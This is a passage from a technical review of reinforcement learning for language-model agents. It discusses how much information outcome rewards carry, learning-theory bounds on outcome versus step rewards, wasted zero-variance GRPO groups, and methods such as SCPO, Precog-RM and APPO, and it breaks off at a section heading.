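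The training algorithm also affects how compact an update is. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the effective rank of LoRA updates, a measure of how many independent directions they use. The effective rank fell consistently during reinforcement learning but grew during supervised fine-tuning in models that benefited from it. In controlled comparisons, a key source of these differences was subtracting the group's mean reward, which GRPO uses as its baseline. A compact update can therefore result partly from this baseline rather than from a lack of information.

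The size of a solution does not determine how long it takes to find. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first trained Qwen3.5-4B with reinforcement learning and an ordinary adapter, then transferred its skills to a tiny adapter by having the trained model score every token. The compressed models kept 84% to 97% of the accuracy in math, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The database tasks allowed up to five turns of queries, so the finding extends at least to short interactions. In math, however, the tiny adapter earned 10% higher rewards with token-level scores than with direct reinforcement learning over the same number of steps. The adapter could store the same solution under either method, but the denser signal led to it faster. Thinking Machines Lab likewise notes that enough capacity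 does not guarantee sample efficiency.

### Ceilings, rare successes and the value of a bit

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges that its figures are upper limits and that a model may learn less from either kind of training. It argues that the difference is too large for this to eliminate. Large models seem to retain much of the information available in pretraining, judging by their size relative to their training data. For pretraining to yield as little information as long agent tasks, models would have to learn less than one bit from a million predictions. This argument supports a large difference in the total amount learned, but not necessarily in the amount learned about any particular task.

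In the debate that *sft v rl* reviews, the researcher Rishabh Agarwal raised another objection, arguing that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change the model more than confirming a one-in-ten solution. By the formula, the rare success does carry more information, about 20 bits compared with 3.3. The one-bit limit applies to the average over all rollouts, so a single rollout can exceed it. But that average includes failures, which sample efficiency also has to count. At a pass rate of one in a million, the average is only about 0.00002 bits per rollout because nearly every rollout fails.

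The most important objection is that some bits are more useful than others. Much of the information in pretraining text has little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Next-token prediction rewards the model for getting all these details right, and improves performance on a given task only as a by-product. A final reward carries far less information, but all of it concerns whether the model succeeded, which is what the developer wants to improve. A few relevant bits can therefore improve the model more than a large number of mostly irrelevant ones.

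As the previous section showed, the effects of helpful choices accumulate over many rollouts, while those of irrelevant ones tend to cancel out. Morris and colleagues point out that a supervised example has no reward to separate the two, so the model has to treat every token as equally worth learning. An experiment by Tan and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained the same adapter on three-digit addition with reinforcement learning and with supervised training. At equal accuracy, supervised training had stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples, and the extra information was evidently not needed for that accuracy.

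A small number of bits can improve a model substantially. In Gernitis's runs, 1,600 final rewards, which carry at most 1,600 bits, raised accuracy on held-out MATH problems from 37.5% to about 52%. One could not have predicted this gain from the bit count alone, without knowing how many bits the gain required.

Supervised training on the model's own successful rollouts computes a loss on every token, but by the calculation in *sft v rl*, it also yields at most about one bit per rollout sampled. The model wrote those rollouts itself, so their only new information about the task is that they succeeded. If this method failed to easily outperform a policy gradient, that would therefore not be further evidence that the relevance of the bits matters more than their number.

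Even when the information in a final reward is relevant, it can be hard to use. In the previous section's example, one choice raises the success rate from 50% to 55%. If the model takes each option half the time, the final reward carries nearly one full bit about success but only 0.0018 bits about which option is better. The rest reflects chance and the other choices in the rollout. For a long agent task, the one-bit ceiling therefore greatly overstates how much a single score reveals about any one decision. Final rewards can work because the information they carry is relevant, but the credit assignment problem remains.

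Outcome-based reinforcement learning also depends on a strong starting model. Rewards can quickly teach a behavior that is only a few bits away from what the model already does, but they could not realistically teach a language from scratch. Agents that learned video games from rewards alone needed enormous amounts of play, partly because they had to learn everything from those rewards, including how to interpret the screen. Developers of language models often add a stage of mid-training, which is further next-token training on examples that resemble the target tasks. This raises the pass rate enough that rewards begin to carry information. In Gernitis's case, the untrained model could already solve 53.5% of MATH problems at least once in four attempts, which is about the trained model's accuracy with one attempt.

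If the pass rate is zero, every reward is 0 and carries no information. Tan and colleagues demonstrated this limit by planting secret numbers in the training data. The model could learn these numbers only from the correct answer. With supervised training, it stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. With GRPO, it stored none of either, because it rarely or never guessed the numbers. Seeing the correct answer once reveals all 26.6 bits of an eight-digit number, while random guessing would earn a reward about once in 100 million attempts.

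## What learning theory proves about final rewards

If the pass rate is low but not zero, a success comes eventually. Learning theory studies how many rollouts a learner needs and how that number grows with the length of the task. Final rewards are provably almost as good as a reward at every step under some assumptions about the task, the data and the learner, but can be exponentially worse under others.

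### A chain of correct actions

Suppose an agent has exactly H turns to complete a task with H steps. At each step, one action moves the agent forward and another leaves it where it is, so a single wrong action prevents it from reaching the end. The reward is 1 if the agent reaches the end and 0 otherwise. If the agent chooses correctly with probability q at every step, its pass rate is q^H.

Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, use this chain to calculate how long GRPO waits for its first learning signal. With groups of K rollouts and an unchanged model, the expected number of groups up to the first success is

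1 / [1 − (1 − q^H)^K]

For groups of eight, the formula gives these averages:

| Probability of each correct action | Groups until first success, 20 steps | Groups until first success, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11 | 8,800 |
| 0.90 | 1.5 | 25 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

The 8,800 groups amount to about 70,000 rollouts, more than three times as many as Liang and colleagues' entire GRPO runs on ALFWorld. Until the first success, GRPO learns nothing from this task. Yet each failed rollout contains about 40 correct actions. A score for every action would identify them in the very first rollout. (Yang and colleagues' own method gives such groups a substitute score for reaching observations that are new to the rollout.)

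The wait depends heavily on the starting model. Raising q from 0.80 to 0.95 shortens it from 8,800 groups to about two. It also depends on the agent having no spare turns. With q = 0.80 and 70 turns for the 50 steps, the agent can take up to 20 wrong actions and still finish, and it succeeds about 97% of the time. The exponential decline therefore occurs only when the agent cannot undo its mistakes or has no time to. In the apple task, ALFWorld's usual turn limit leaves plenty of time to recover.

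The final reward is also only one cause of the wait. GRPO learns only from the scores, so it has to wait for a success by chance. A learner that also used the environment's replies could remember which actions had moved it forward. Even if its first guess at every new step were wrong, it would know the right action for 25 steps after one rollout, 38 after two and all 50 after six, so it would succeed by the seventh.

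### Recovering step rewards from totals

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from outcomes can be statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the horizon H. In the paper's setting, each step has a reward that depends only on the current state and action, and the outcome is the sum of these rewards. The learner works offline, from a fixed collection of rollouts.

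Their method reconstructs the missing step rewards. It takes half of the rollouts and fits a reward function whose sums match the observed totals as closely as possible. It then uses this function to label every step in the other half, and passes the labeled rollouts to any algorithm that expects step rewards. The fitted rewards misjudge the value of a policy by at most the order of

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

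Here n is the number of rollouts, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails, and C measures how well the data cover the policy's behavior. Reducing the error to ε therefore takes on the order of H³ · C · log(|R|/δ) / ε² rollouts. If C stays the same, doubling the length of the task multiplies this number by eight, but in the chain, doubling the length squares the expected number of rollouts until the first success.

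A good fit to the totals could hide large errors that cancel, with one step's reward too high and another's too low. A small example shows why this does little harm. Suppose an agent can enter a kitchen by route A or B and then do chore C or D, and the data contain the combinations A–C, A–D and B–C. If the fitted rewards match all three totals, their errors satisfy

e_A + e_C = 0, e_A + e_D = 0, e_B + e_C = 0

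Adding the last two equations and subtracting the first gives e_B + e_D = 0. The fitted rewards therefore predict the right total for B–D, even though no rollout combined B and D. The rewards for both routes might be 0.1 too high and those for both chores 0.1 too low, but these errors would not change which complete rollout is best.

The argument works because both routes lead to the same kitchen, where each chore earns the same reward whichever route the agent took. This follows from the Markov property, which says that what happens next depends only on the current state. The full proof applies the same reasoning to every state that appears often in the data. If the summed error before such a state varied much between rollouts, the error in the totals would vary too, and the fit would be poor. States where the summed error varies much must therefore be rare in the data, and good coverage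 ensures that they are also fairly rare under the new policy.

Jia and colleagues measure coverage with C, the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in a state and how often the data-collecting policy did. The data must contain every action the new policy takes in every state it reaches, but these actions need not appear together in one rollout. Suppose the data come from random choices between two actions at each of 20 steps, and the choices do not affect later states. For a new policy that follows one fixed sequence, C is 2, because each of its actions appears in half of the rollouts. The complete sequence appears in only about one rollout in a million, so a bound based on complete rollouts would grow with a ratio of about a million instead of 2.

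Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determine the polynomial factor separating learning from total rewards and learning from step rewards when each step's reward is at most 1. With good coverage, learning from totals takes on the order of H⁴/ε² rollouts, whereas earlier work had put the minimum for step rewards at H³/ε². (Jia and colleagues limit the total to 1 instead of each step, so their H³ is on a different scale.) Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can avoid the extra factor of H, using a task with one state per step, two actions and deterministic transitions, which rules out exploration or poor coverage as the cause. At 50 steps, learning from totals takes roughly 50 times as many rollouts, apart from constants and logarithmic terms.

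*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) compares supervised learners that see only an expert's final answer with learners that see every token leading to it. When learners see only the answers, the number of examples they need can grow with the length of the reasoning at almost any rate from constant to linear, depending on what they have to learn. When they see the full reasoning, the number does not depend on its length. In both cases the learners are given correct answers, so they never have to find one by trial and error.

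A trainer that can restart the environment from intermediate points can also get step rewards by estimating each action's advantage from extra rollouts that start before and after it, much as Jung and colleagues tested segments. Jia and colleagues prove that using the advantages under any policy as step rewards leads to the same optimal policy as the original reward. Rewarding each step with the chance of success, rather than the change in that chance, can lead to a worse policy.

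### When every step must succeed

The results so far assume that the outcome is a sum. Ren and Xie also study an "all-success" rule, under which the outcome is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, so it is the product of the step results. They prove that any offline learner may need more than 2^(H−2) rollouts to get within 1/8 of the best possible expected reward, even if the environment is deterministic and C is at most 2. That is about 260,000 rollouts at 20 steps and 280 trillion at 50.

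The kitchen argument fails here because the outcome provides no information about any one step unless all the other steps succeed. A rollout with 19 successful steps out of 20 gets the same score as a rollout with none.

The chain at the start of this section is an all-success task, but its outcome can also be written as a sum if the state records how far the agent has come and only the last move earns a reward of 1. Jia and colleagues' theorem then applies, but the coverage is poor. With q = 0.80 and 50 steps, the model makes the last move in about one rollout in 70,000, while a perfect agent always makes it, so C is about 70,000. The task is therefore still hard when written as a sum, but the difficulty now comes from the coverage instead of the outcome rule.

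### Exploring with only a final score

An online learner can fill gaps in its data by choosing what to try next, which an offline learner cannot do. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an online algorithm that learns from outcomes alone. The algorithm finds the reward and value functions that predict the highest reward while still fitting the scores so far, then acts on them. If the prediction is wrong, the new rollouts help to expose the error. For function classes of limited complexity, the algorithm needs on the order of C_cov · H³/ε² rollouts. C_cov, the coverability, is a property of the environment, defined as the lowest value of C that any one data distribution could achieve for all policies at once.

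In the 50-step chain, C_cov is at most 100, because there are at most 50 possible positions at any step, with two actions each. The bound therefore grows only polynomially with the length of the chain. But for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, it is 100 × 50³ / 0.01, or 1.25 billion rollouts, far more than the 70,000 GRPO needs on average to get its first success by chance. The bound limits how fast the worst case can grow with length, but it doesn't predict how many rollouts a particular task will take.

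Chen and colleagues also show that a learner can get stuck if it divides the final reward among the steps and then uses that division to guide exploration. In their example, the first of two steps is worth 0.20, and the second is worth 0.20 with action 1 or 0.19 with action 2. A mistaken reward function assigns 0 to the first step and values the second at 0.38 with action 1 or 0.39 with action 2. A learner using this function keeps choosing action 2 because the total it receives, 0.39, matches its prediction. It never discovers that action 1 would have earned 0.40.

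Their most negative result is a two-step task in which step rewards are exponentially more useful than outcomes. The learner has to find a hidden direction v in a space with d dimensions, and it has a list of candidates. In the first step it picks a candidate a, and its action in the second step does not matter. The average rewards are

Step 1: ⅓ · [1 + a·v + max(0, a·v − b)]

Step 2: ⅓ · [1 − a·v]

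The product a·v measures how closely the two directions agree, and equals 1 if they are identical. The threshold b is so high that only the correct candidate exceeds it. In the sum of the two rewards, the a·v terms cancel, leaving

⅔ + ⅓ · max(0, a·v − b)

The average outcome is therefore 7/9 for the correct candidate and 2/3 for every wrong one, however close it is to the correct one. A learner that sees only outcomes has to test the candidates one by one, and their number can grow exponentially with d. At d = 100, the construction allows about 640 million candidates.

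The task is much easier with step rewards because the second reward is a linear function of v, so each test gives an equation for v. A set of d well-chosen tests would be enough to solve for v if there were no noise. With noise, on the order of d²/ε² rollouts are enough.

This is consistent with the algorithm's positive guarantee, because each candidate here requires a different first action. No single data distribution can cover them all well, so C_cov is as large as the number of candidates. The example proves that step rewards can contain useful information that is missing entirely from the outcome. But it requires one step's gain to exactly offset the next step's loss, and there is no reason to expect this in ordinary agent tasks.

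### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study a setting closer to language-model training. A pretrained base model writes a response of N tokens from a vocabulary of size k. Each prompt has one correct response, and only that response earns a reward of 1. To make the mathematics manageable, they train a single linear layer and keep the rest of the model fixed.

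Suppose the base model gives the correct response with probability α. A variant of policy gradient can raise this probability to 1 − ε with on the order of (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² reward queries, where γ is the margin by which an ideal model scores each correct token above the alternatives. This is close to the best any algorithm can do. Outcome rewards can therefore efficiently strengthen behavior that the base model already shows occasionally. Improvement takes relatively few queries if the base model succeeds 10% of the time, and up to ten times as many if it succeeds 1% of the time.

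The barrier concerns prompts on which the base model does no better than random guessing, where α is about k^(−N). To reduce the average error below ε, training has to succeed on all but a fraction ε of the prompts, so the number of queries needed depends on α for the hardest prompts it must solve. If 5% of prompts have an α of 0.001 or less, reducing the error to 5% takes on the order of 1,000/γ² queries. Once only prompts at the guessing level remain, further progress can take on the order of k^N queries. In the worst case, this happens at roughly the error rate that supervised pretraining already reached. The barrier applies to every algorithm that learns from outcome rewards, and no pretraining method can avoid it in general.

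If a checker gives a process reward after each token, indicating whether the response is correct so far, the worst case falls from the order of k^N queries to the order of N · k. Similarly, a four-digit lock takes up to 10,000 tries if it opens only on the full combination, but at most 40 if it clicks at each correct digit. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume that the checker is always right and leave open how to train one.

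An experiment tested the theory on artificial prompts in 32 clusters, with responses of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 32. For four cluster centers, the base model gave the correct response with a probability below 10⁻¹². Training with outcome rewards for 4,000 steps, with 1,024 responses per step, improved none of the four. Process rewards improved the four on average. Prompts that started with a higher probability of a correct response improved with outcome rewards too. However, the cluster centers were at right angles to each other, so progress on one could help little with the others. Agent tasks often have more in common. For example, an agent that learns to heat an apple has learned most of what it needs to heat a tomato.

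They also compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-8B on 500 math problems, with 64 attempts per problem. The post-trained model did better overall, but on the hardest problems both versions failed every time. This is consistent with a barrier, but the pass rates may not have been zero, since a model with a 1% pass rate on a problem would fail all 64 attempts about half the time.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that finding a response that scores well may take exponentially many queries, even with a reward function available. This barrier is compatible with Jia and colleagues' result, which concerns estimating rewards. They show that a learner can do this from a moderate number of rollouts if the data cover the relevant behavior.

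### Which assumptions fit language agents

Jia and colleagues' theorem depends on different rollouts passing through the same states. For a language model, the state is usually the entire text so far, so two rollouts that differ in one early token never share a state again. Jia and colleagues note that their coverage measure then essentially reduces to coverage of complete rollouts. As a result, the theorem loses its exponential advantage over earlier bounds.

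The environment may have much simpler states. Once the agent in the apple task is holding the apple, the rest of the task does not depend on where it searched first. A learner that used these simpler states could combine evidence from many rollouts. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) reintroduces them into language-model training and presents them as a way past the performance plateau of current methods.

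The assumption that outcomes are sums also fits the apple task poorly, because the task gives no credit for a partly finished job. This resembles the all-success rule, except that the agent can usually retry a failed step.

The base-model barrier most closely matches current practice, since it concerns policy gradients, a pretrained model and rewards of 0 or 1. Agents can usually complete a task in many ways, so the barrier's assumption of a single correct response is too pessimistic for them, and their initial pass rate can be far above k^(−N). Pretraining also helps. According to *The Coverage Principle* (2025), next-token prediction implicitly steers a model toward giving good responses a reasonable probability, which is necessary and sufficient for later training to succeed.

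A positive result holds only for the algorithm in the proof, whatever the assumptions. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, for example, searches entire classes of reward and value functions for the most promising pair, which they describe as computationally inefficient. GRPO instead samples from the current model and has no mechanism for seeking out actions that the model rarely tries. A lower bound for all algorithms does apply to GRPO, but it shows only that some tasks of the given kind are hard.

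In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) assume that the reward is a linear function of d known features, so even a poor response provides information about better ones. A method that only samples from its current model may still need as many scored responses as it takes to get a good one from the base model by chance. Deliberate exploration can reduce this to the order of d²/ε² scored responses for a target error of ε, however weak the base model is. However, the model may still have to generate as many responses, scored or not, as chance sampling would require.

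For math problems, generating many answers and scoring only a few could save a meaningful amount of work, but an agent usually has to act in the environment to produce a rollout, so skipping the score saves little. Foster and colleagues show that exploring at the level of tokens or turns can also reduce the amount of generation needed, but this requires further assumptions. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) points out that it is unclear whether any exploration technique from earlier deep reinforcement learning will scale to modern language models. Without one that does, GRPO's progress on a hard task depends on how often the current model happens to succeed.

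## Measurements of wasted and unused rollouts

GRPO can learn from a task only if some rollouts in a group succeed and others fail. In published training runs, the share of groups that do not meet this condition ranges from about 40% to more than 90%. Researchers have also searched rollout transcripts for useful information that the final score leaves out.

### How often a group gives no update

*Selective Rollout* (Zhai and Wang, 2026) sampled a group of eight rollouts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 100 ALFWorld tasks, with a limit of 30 turns. All eight rollouts failed in 25 groups and all eight succeeded in 14, while the other 61 groups had mixed results. The 39 groups with uniform results, called zero-variance groups, gave no learning signal. Zero-variance groups also made up about 40% of groups on average over 60 iterations of GRPO training.

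A moderate success rate does not prevent this. Before training, the model solved 39.5% of a separate set of test tasks. If every task had a pass rate of 40%, fewer than 2% of groups of eight would be uniform, so pass rates must vary widely between tasks, with many close to 0 or 1. For a task with pass rate p and a group of K rollouts, the probability of a zero-variance group is

p^K + (1 − p)^K

| Pass rate | Zero-variance groups, K = 8 | Zero-variance groups, K = 16 |
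|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 25% or 75% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% |

Larger groups are less often empty, but each one uses more rollouts. At a pass rate of 1%, 800 rollouts produce between seven and eight mixed groups on average, whether the trainer divides them into groups of 8 or 16. The share of empty groups is therefore a poor way to compare waste across group sizes.

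The wasted share can be much higher than in ALFWorld. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, trained two small Qwen models to call software tools, one on single requests and the other on longer conversations. Only about 20% of the prompts in each run gave a learning signal, although the researchers had already removed prompts that were too easy or too hard from the single-request data. However, each rollout was a single response to a given conversation history, so these figures do not describe complete agent tasks.

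Empty groups can also become more common as training proceeds. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained agents that operate phone apps through their graphical user interface (GUI). The share of advantages within 0.01 of zero rose from 14% at the start of training to 48% later. They explain that the model becomes more predictable as it trains, so it more often gives the same answer throughout a group. These agents received a reward for every step, based on how well it matched a reference action, but scoring each step does not prevent empty groups if the model takes the same action every time.

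### What empty groups cost

Generating rollouts took about 95% of the training time in Zhai and Wang's setup, so an empty group took almost as long as a useful one. If a trainer could replace every empty group with a mixed one without generating more rollouts, it would get about 1.6 times as many useful groups at the ALFWorld rate, and five times as many if only 20% of groups were useful. These factors are rough limits on the gain from filtering. They treat all mixed groups as equally useful, although a group with four successes gives a less noisy comparison than a group with one.

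Empty groups also shrink the update from the other groups, because the trainer averages the loss over all rollouts in a batch, including those with an advantage of zero. If four of the ten groups in a batch are empty, the average gradient is 60% as large as it would be for the six mixed groups alone. The gradient still points in the same direction, so no information is lost, and with a basic optimizer a higher learning rate would make up for the smaller size.

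A trainer can remove empty groups at different points. According to Zhai and Wang, DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops them after their rollouts are complete, which undoes the dilution but doesn't recover the compute used for the rollouts. Before generating any rollouts, GRESO, a method tested on math problems, uses rewards from earlier passes through the data to predict which prompts will be uninformative.

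Liu and colleagues also propose a filter based on past results. They found that a prompt with only correct responses in one pass had an over 80% chance of being all-correct again in the next, and over 90% in the longer conversations. Their filter therefore skips prompts that were all-correct in the last one or two passes. It keeps prompts on which every response failed, which the model may still need to learn. They combine the filter with a technique that updates the model on only the most varied subset of the rollouts, because in their setup the updates took three to five times as much computation as generating the responses. They report that the two techniques together substantially shorten training without reducing performance.

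Zhai and Wang's method stops a group of rollouts partway through if they are nearly identical. After ten turns, it compares the action sequences of every pair of rollouts in the group. For each pair, it counts the actions that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into the other, and divides by the length. If the average over all pairs is below 0.12, the trainer stops the group and leaves it out of the update.

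On the original 100 groups, this rule would have stopped 7 of the 14 all-successful groups and 10 of the 25 all-failed ones, but also 4 mixed groups. In all 4 mixed groups, the rollouts searched the drawers in the same order and diverged only later. Stopping these 21 groups would have saved 14% of the turns, counting each rollout at the full 30 turns. A rule that stopped all 39 all-successful and all-failed groups and no mixed ones would have saved 26%, because a third of each rollout is already over by turn 10.

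In full training runs with four random seeds, the rule shortened training by 10.7% on average. Success on 50 test tasks was 44.0% with the rule and 41.5% without it. This difference, little more than one test task per run, is not statistically significant, and one of the four seeds did worse with the rule. Ordinary GRPO had gained only 2 points from 4,800 rollouts, so the experiment could hardly have detected a change in learning speed.

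Zhai and Wang attribute the better test results to less dilution of the gradient by rollouts with zero advantage. The rule lowered the share of these rollouts from about 40% to 28%, which should enlarge the gradient by a factor of 1.20, and they measured 1.16. But the runs used AdamW, an optimizer that divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so a uniform increase in the gradient would largely cancel out. Their explanation for the better results is therefore not well supported, although the time savings are.

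### When more useful groups did not help

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) tested whether reducing the number of empty groups improves results, as it should if they are the main obstacle to learning. Qwen3-8B had to make a simple decision about whether an assistant should speak or stay silent at a given point in a group conversation. It reasoned in writing first and received a reward if its decision was correct. The original GRPO runs used 16 prompts per iteration, and about 15 of the 16 groups were empty.

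A further run raised the temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 to make sampling more random, doubled the group size to 16, and extended training from 150 to 250 iterations. The share of empty groups fell to about 3 in 16, and the usable gradient grew an estimated five- to tenfold. But performance on held-out conversations leveled off in the same range as before.

Uninformative rewards can't explain this plateau, since with only two options even a reward of 0 reveals the correct decision. The task also left room for improvement, because supervised training on the correct decisions, without written reasoning, reached 0.620 on a measure that weights speaking and silence equally. On the same measure, the untrained model scored 0.536 when it reasoned first, and the original reinforcement learning runs scored 0.520 and 0.549.

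Some of the additional mixed groups may have taught the model little. A higher temperature causes more random slips on prompts the model usually gets right, and correcting those slips does not improve its judgment elsewhere. Mendi and Bent point instead to prompts on which the model is confidently wrong, where all its rollouts make the same mistake and GRPO cannot correct it. They suggest that a value model or a baseline shared across prompts could provide a signal in these cases. A group's lack of signal is thus partly due to GRPO's baseline and not only to the outcome reward.

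The experiment is limited as evidence about agents because each rollout contained only one decision, so training did not require identifying which of many turns mattered. The held-out set also had only 60 items, too few to detect a small gain, and three settings changed at once. Still, the result shows that a large increase in the share of useful groups does not always improve a model.

### Steps that failures share with successes

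Even in a mixed group, GRPO lowers the probability of every action in a failed rollout, including actions that also occur in successful ones. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, try to recover some of this shared progress. Their method, SCPO, builds on GiGPO, an extension of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same environment state in different rollouts. SCPO adds four operations:

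1. It takes the longest successful rollout in the group as a reference.
2. A fixed text-matching model compares every step of a failed rollout with every step of the reference and gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1. The text of a step consists of the action and the resulting observation.
3. A failed step earns credit if its similarity to a reference step is at least 0.6 and that step lies beyond all reference steps already used for credit.
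4. The credit is (similarity − 0.4) / 0.6. On ALFWorld, the trainer adds half of it to the return for that step. A similarity of 0.8 therefore adds about 0.33.

The third rule keeps an agent from accumulating credit by repeating the same action. Without it, average success on ALFWorld fell from 93.7% to 90.1%.

With Qwen2.5-1.5B, SCPO reached 93.7% success on ALFWorld and 74.8% on WebShop, compared with GiGPO's published 86.7% and 65.0%. With the 7-billion-parameter version, the gains were 4.5 points on ALFWorld and 4.7 on WebShop. SCPO used the same settings as GiGPO, including the number of rollouts, so the improvement is in sample efficiency. Some of the largest gains on ALFWorld came from tasks with two objects, where a rollout can easily complete half the task and still fail. Success on these tasks rose from 76.4% to 90.9%. Text matching added about 10% to the time per iteration.

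Xu and colleagues examined 2,555 steps from early training to find out which ones SCPO credited. Of the failed steps that received credit, 74% exactly matched a step in a successful rollout, including the observation. SCPO credits only steps that resemble a successful one, so this high share mostly confirms that the selection worked. It does not mean that 74% of all failed steps were correct.

A step that exactly matches one in a successful rollout can still be a mistake. In the apple task, the successful agent heated the apple and then returned to the open fridge. An agent that skipped the microwave could carry a cold apple to the same fridge, take the same action and see the same contents. The text-matching model would treat the two steps as identical. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a step can resemble part of a success and still be irrelevant or harmful where it occurs.

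They also argue that giving similar steps opposite credit sends the model conflicting signals. But the earlier calculation for two commands showed that such signals still favor helpful steps on average, so the conflict adds noise but no consistent error. SCPO's gains are consistent with the view that reducing this noise speeds up learning.

One comparison complicates this explanation. By default, SCPO processes the failed steps in an order based on text length, which the training software already uses to balance its workload. Processing them in chronological order lowered average success to 90.4%. If the credit measured progress through the task, one would expect chronological order to work at least as well. The difference is within the variation between runs, so the comparison is inconclusive.

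SCPO needs at least one success in the group, so it cannot use groups where every rollout failed. It brought no clear improvement in preliminary tests on math and programming. Xu and colleagues suspect that their text-matching model could not distinguish a correct step in a derivation from a subtly incorrect one.

### Predicting the result from the transcript

A trainer could stop a rollout early and save the remaining turns if the transcript so far showed whether it would succeed. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, tested this on customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis. They used only tasks on which the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and collected 50 rollouts per task from each of three models. They converted every action and observation into a list of numbers with a fixed text encoder, then tested whether classifiers could separate the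 successes from the failures.

Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On complete rollouts, the best simple classifier for each combination of model and benchmark scored between 0.77 and 0.95, with about 33 labeled rollouts per task. Precog-RM, a transformer that Gill and colleagues trained across many tasks, needs far fewer. It averages its representations of a few known successes, does the same for a few known failures, and checks which average is closer to a new rollout. With two successes and two failures, it matched or exceeded the best simple classifier with eight of each.

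Predictions from partial rollouts were less reliable. Precog-RM stopped a rollout when its estimated chance of success or failure exceeded a threshold:

| Benchmark | Threshold | Rollouts stopped early | Correct predictions among them | Turns saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 90% | 45% | 84% | 20% |
| Function calling | 90% | 37% | 90% | 16% |

Lowering the threshold to 80% roughly doubled the savings, but accuracy fell to 74% and 77%. In medical diagnosis, accuracy was close to chance at every threshold, apparently because Precog-RM can't detect early enough what decides the result. Precog-RM also failed to generalize to benchmarks missing from its training data, although it did work with new models on benchmarks it had been trained on.

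Gill and colleagues then used these predictions in GRPO training of Qwen3-8B on customer service tasks. When Precog-RM was confident enough, the trainer stopped the rollout and used the predicted result as its reward. The untrained model solved 20.8% of the test tasks, and ordinary GRPO with 16,000 rollouts raised this to 35.0%. The most cautious setting saved 10.1% of the computation and reached 35.6%. A more aggressive setting, which used completed rollouts from a larger model as its initial examples, saved 47.3% and reached 31.9%, or 78% of ordinary GRPO's gain. Saving 63.0% preserved only 53% of the gain.

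With three runs per setting, most of these differences are within the noise. But among the settings that didn't use a larger model, the two with the largest savings also ended below ordinary GRPO, at 32.8% and 30.8%. All settings collected the same number of rollouts, so the method improves compute efficiency but not sample efficiency.

A good prediction also does not identify what caused the result. A classifier could learn that repeated "check" commands usually precede failure, but removing them from the failed tomato attempt would not have heated the tomato. To establish that a step matters, researchers have to restart the rollout before and after it, as Jung and colleagues did.

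### Where the decisive choices lie

Restarting a rollout from every token would take far too much compute, so a trainer has to choose where to branch. Agent methods often branch at tool calls or at tokens where the model is uncertain. The usual measure of this uncertainty is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In *APPO*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined both choices in rollouts that combined written reasoning with tool use.

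The points of highest entropy were spread throughout the reasoning rather than concentrated around tool calls. When Wang and colleagues generated new continuations from different tokens, those from higher-entropy tokens did not consistently have more uncertain final results. Some high-entropy tokens, such as "verify", can change the direction of the reasoning. Others were rare nouns, such as the names of months, where uncertainty about the next word is a poor predictor of success.

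The training method APPO therefore combines entropy with a second measure. Partway through an update, it measures how much more likely the updated model is to generate the text after a token than the version that wrote it. Text closer to the token counts more, with the weight halving every 32 tokens. APPO puts the two measures on a common scale, multiplies them, and branches from the tokens with the highest scores. In the main setup, it generates four complete rollouts and three branches from each, for a total of 16.

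Averaged over ten math and question-answering datasets, Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.5 with GRPO, 58.3 with ARPO and 62.2 with APPO. Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.1, 55.3 and 57.4 with the same three methods. ARPO is an earlier method that branches at uncertain tokens after tool calls. On the five question-answering datasets, APPO with one rollout and three branches per question scored 53.9, compared with 52.7 for ARPO with 16 rollouts in total. Both methods score only final answers, so this suggests a considerable gain in sample efficiency without intermediate rewards.

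The choice of branching points explains only part of that gain. On the same five datasets, selecting tokens by entropy alone lowered APPO's benchmark score with Qwen from 58.1 to 56.3. Removing a separate rule, which gives larger advantages to tokens followed by text that the update favors, lowered it to 54.7. The score APPO uses to select tokens measures only indirectly whether a choice affects the result. It partly reflects what the model has just learned to prefer, which may be wrong. Wang and colleagues use it as a substitute for generating many continuations from each point, which would take more computation.

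### Information self-locking

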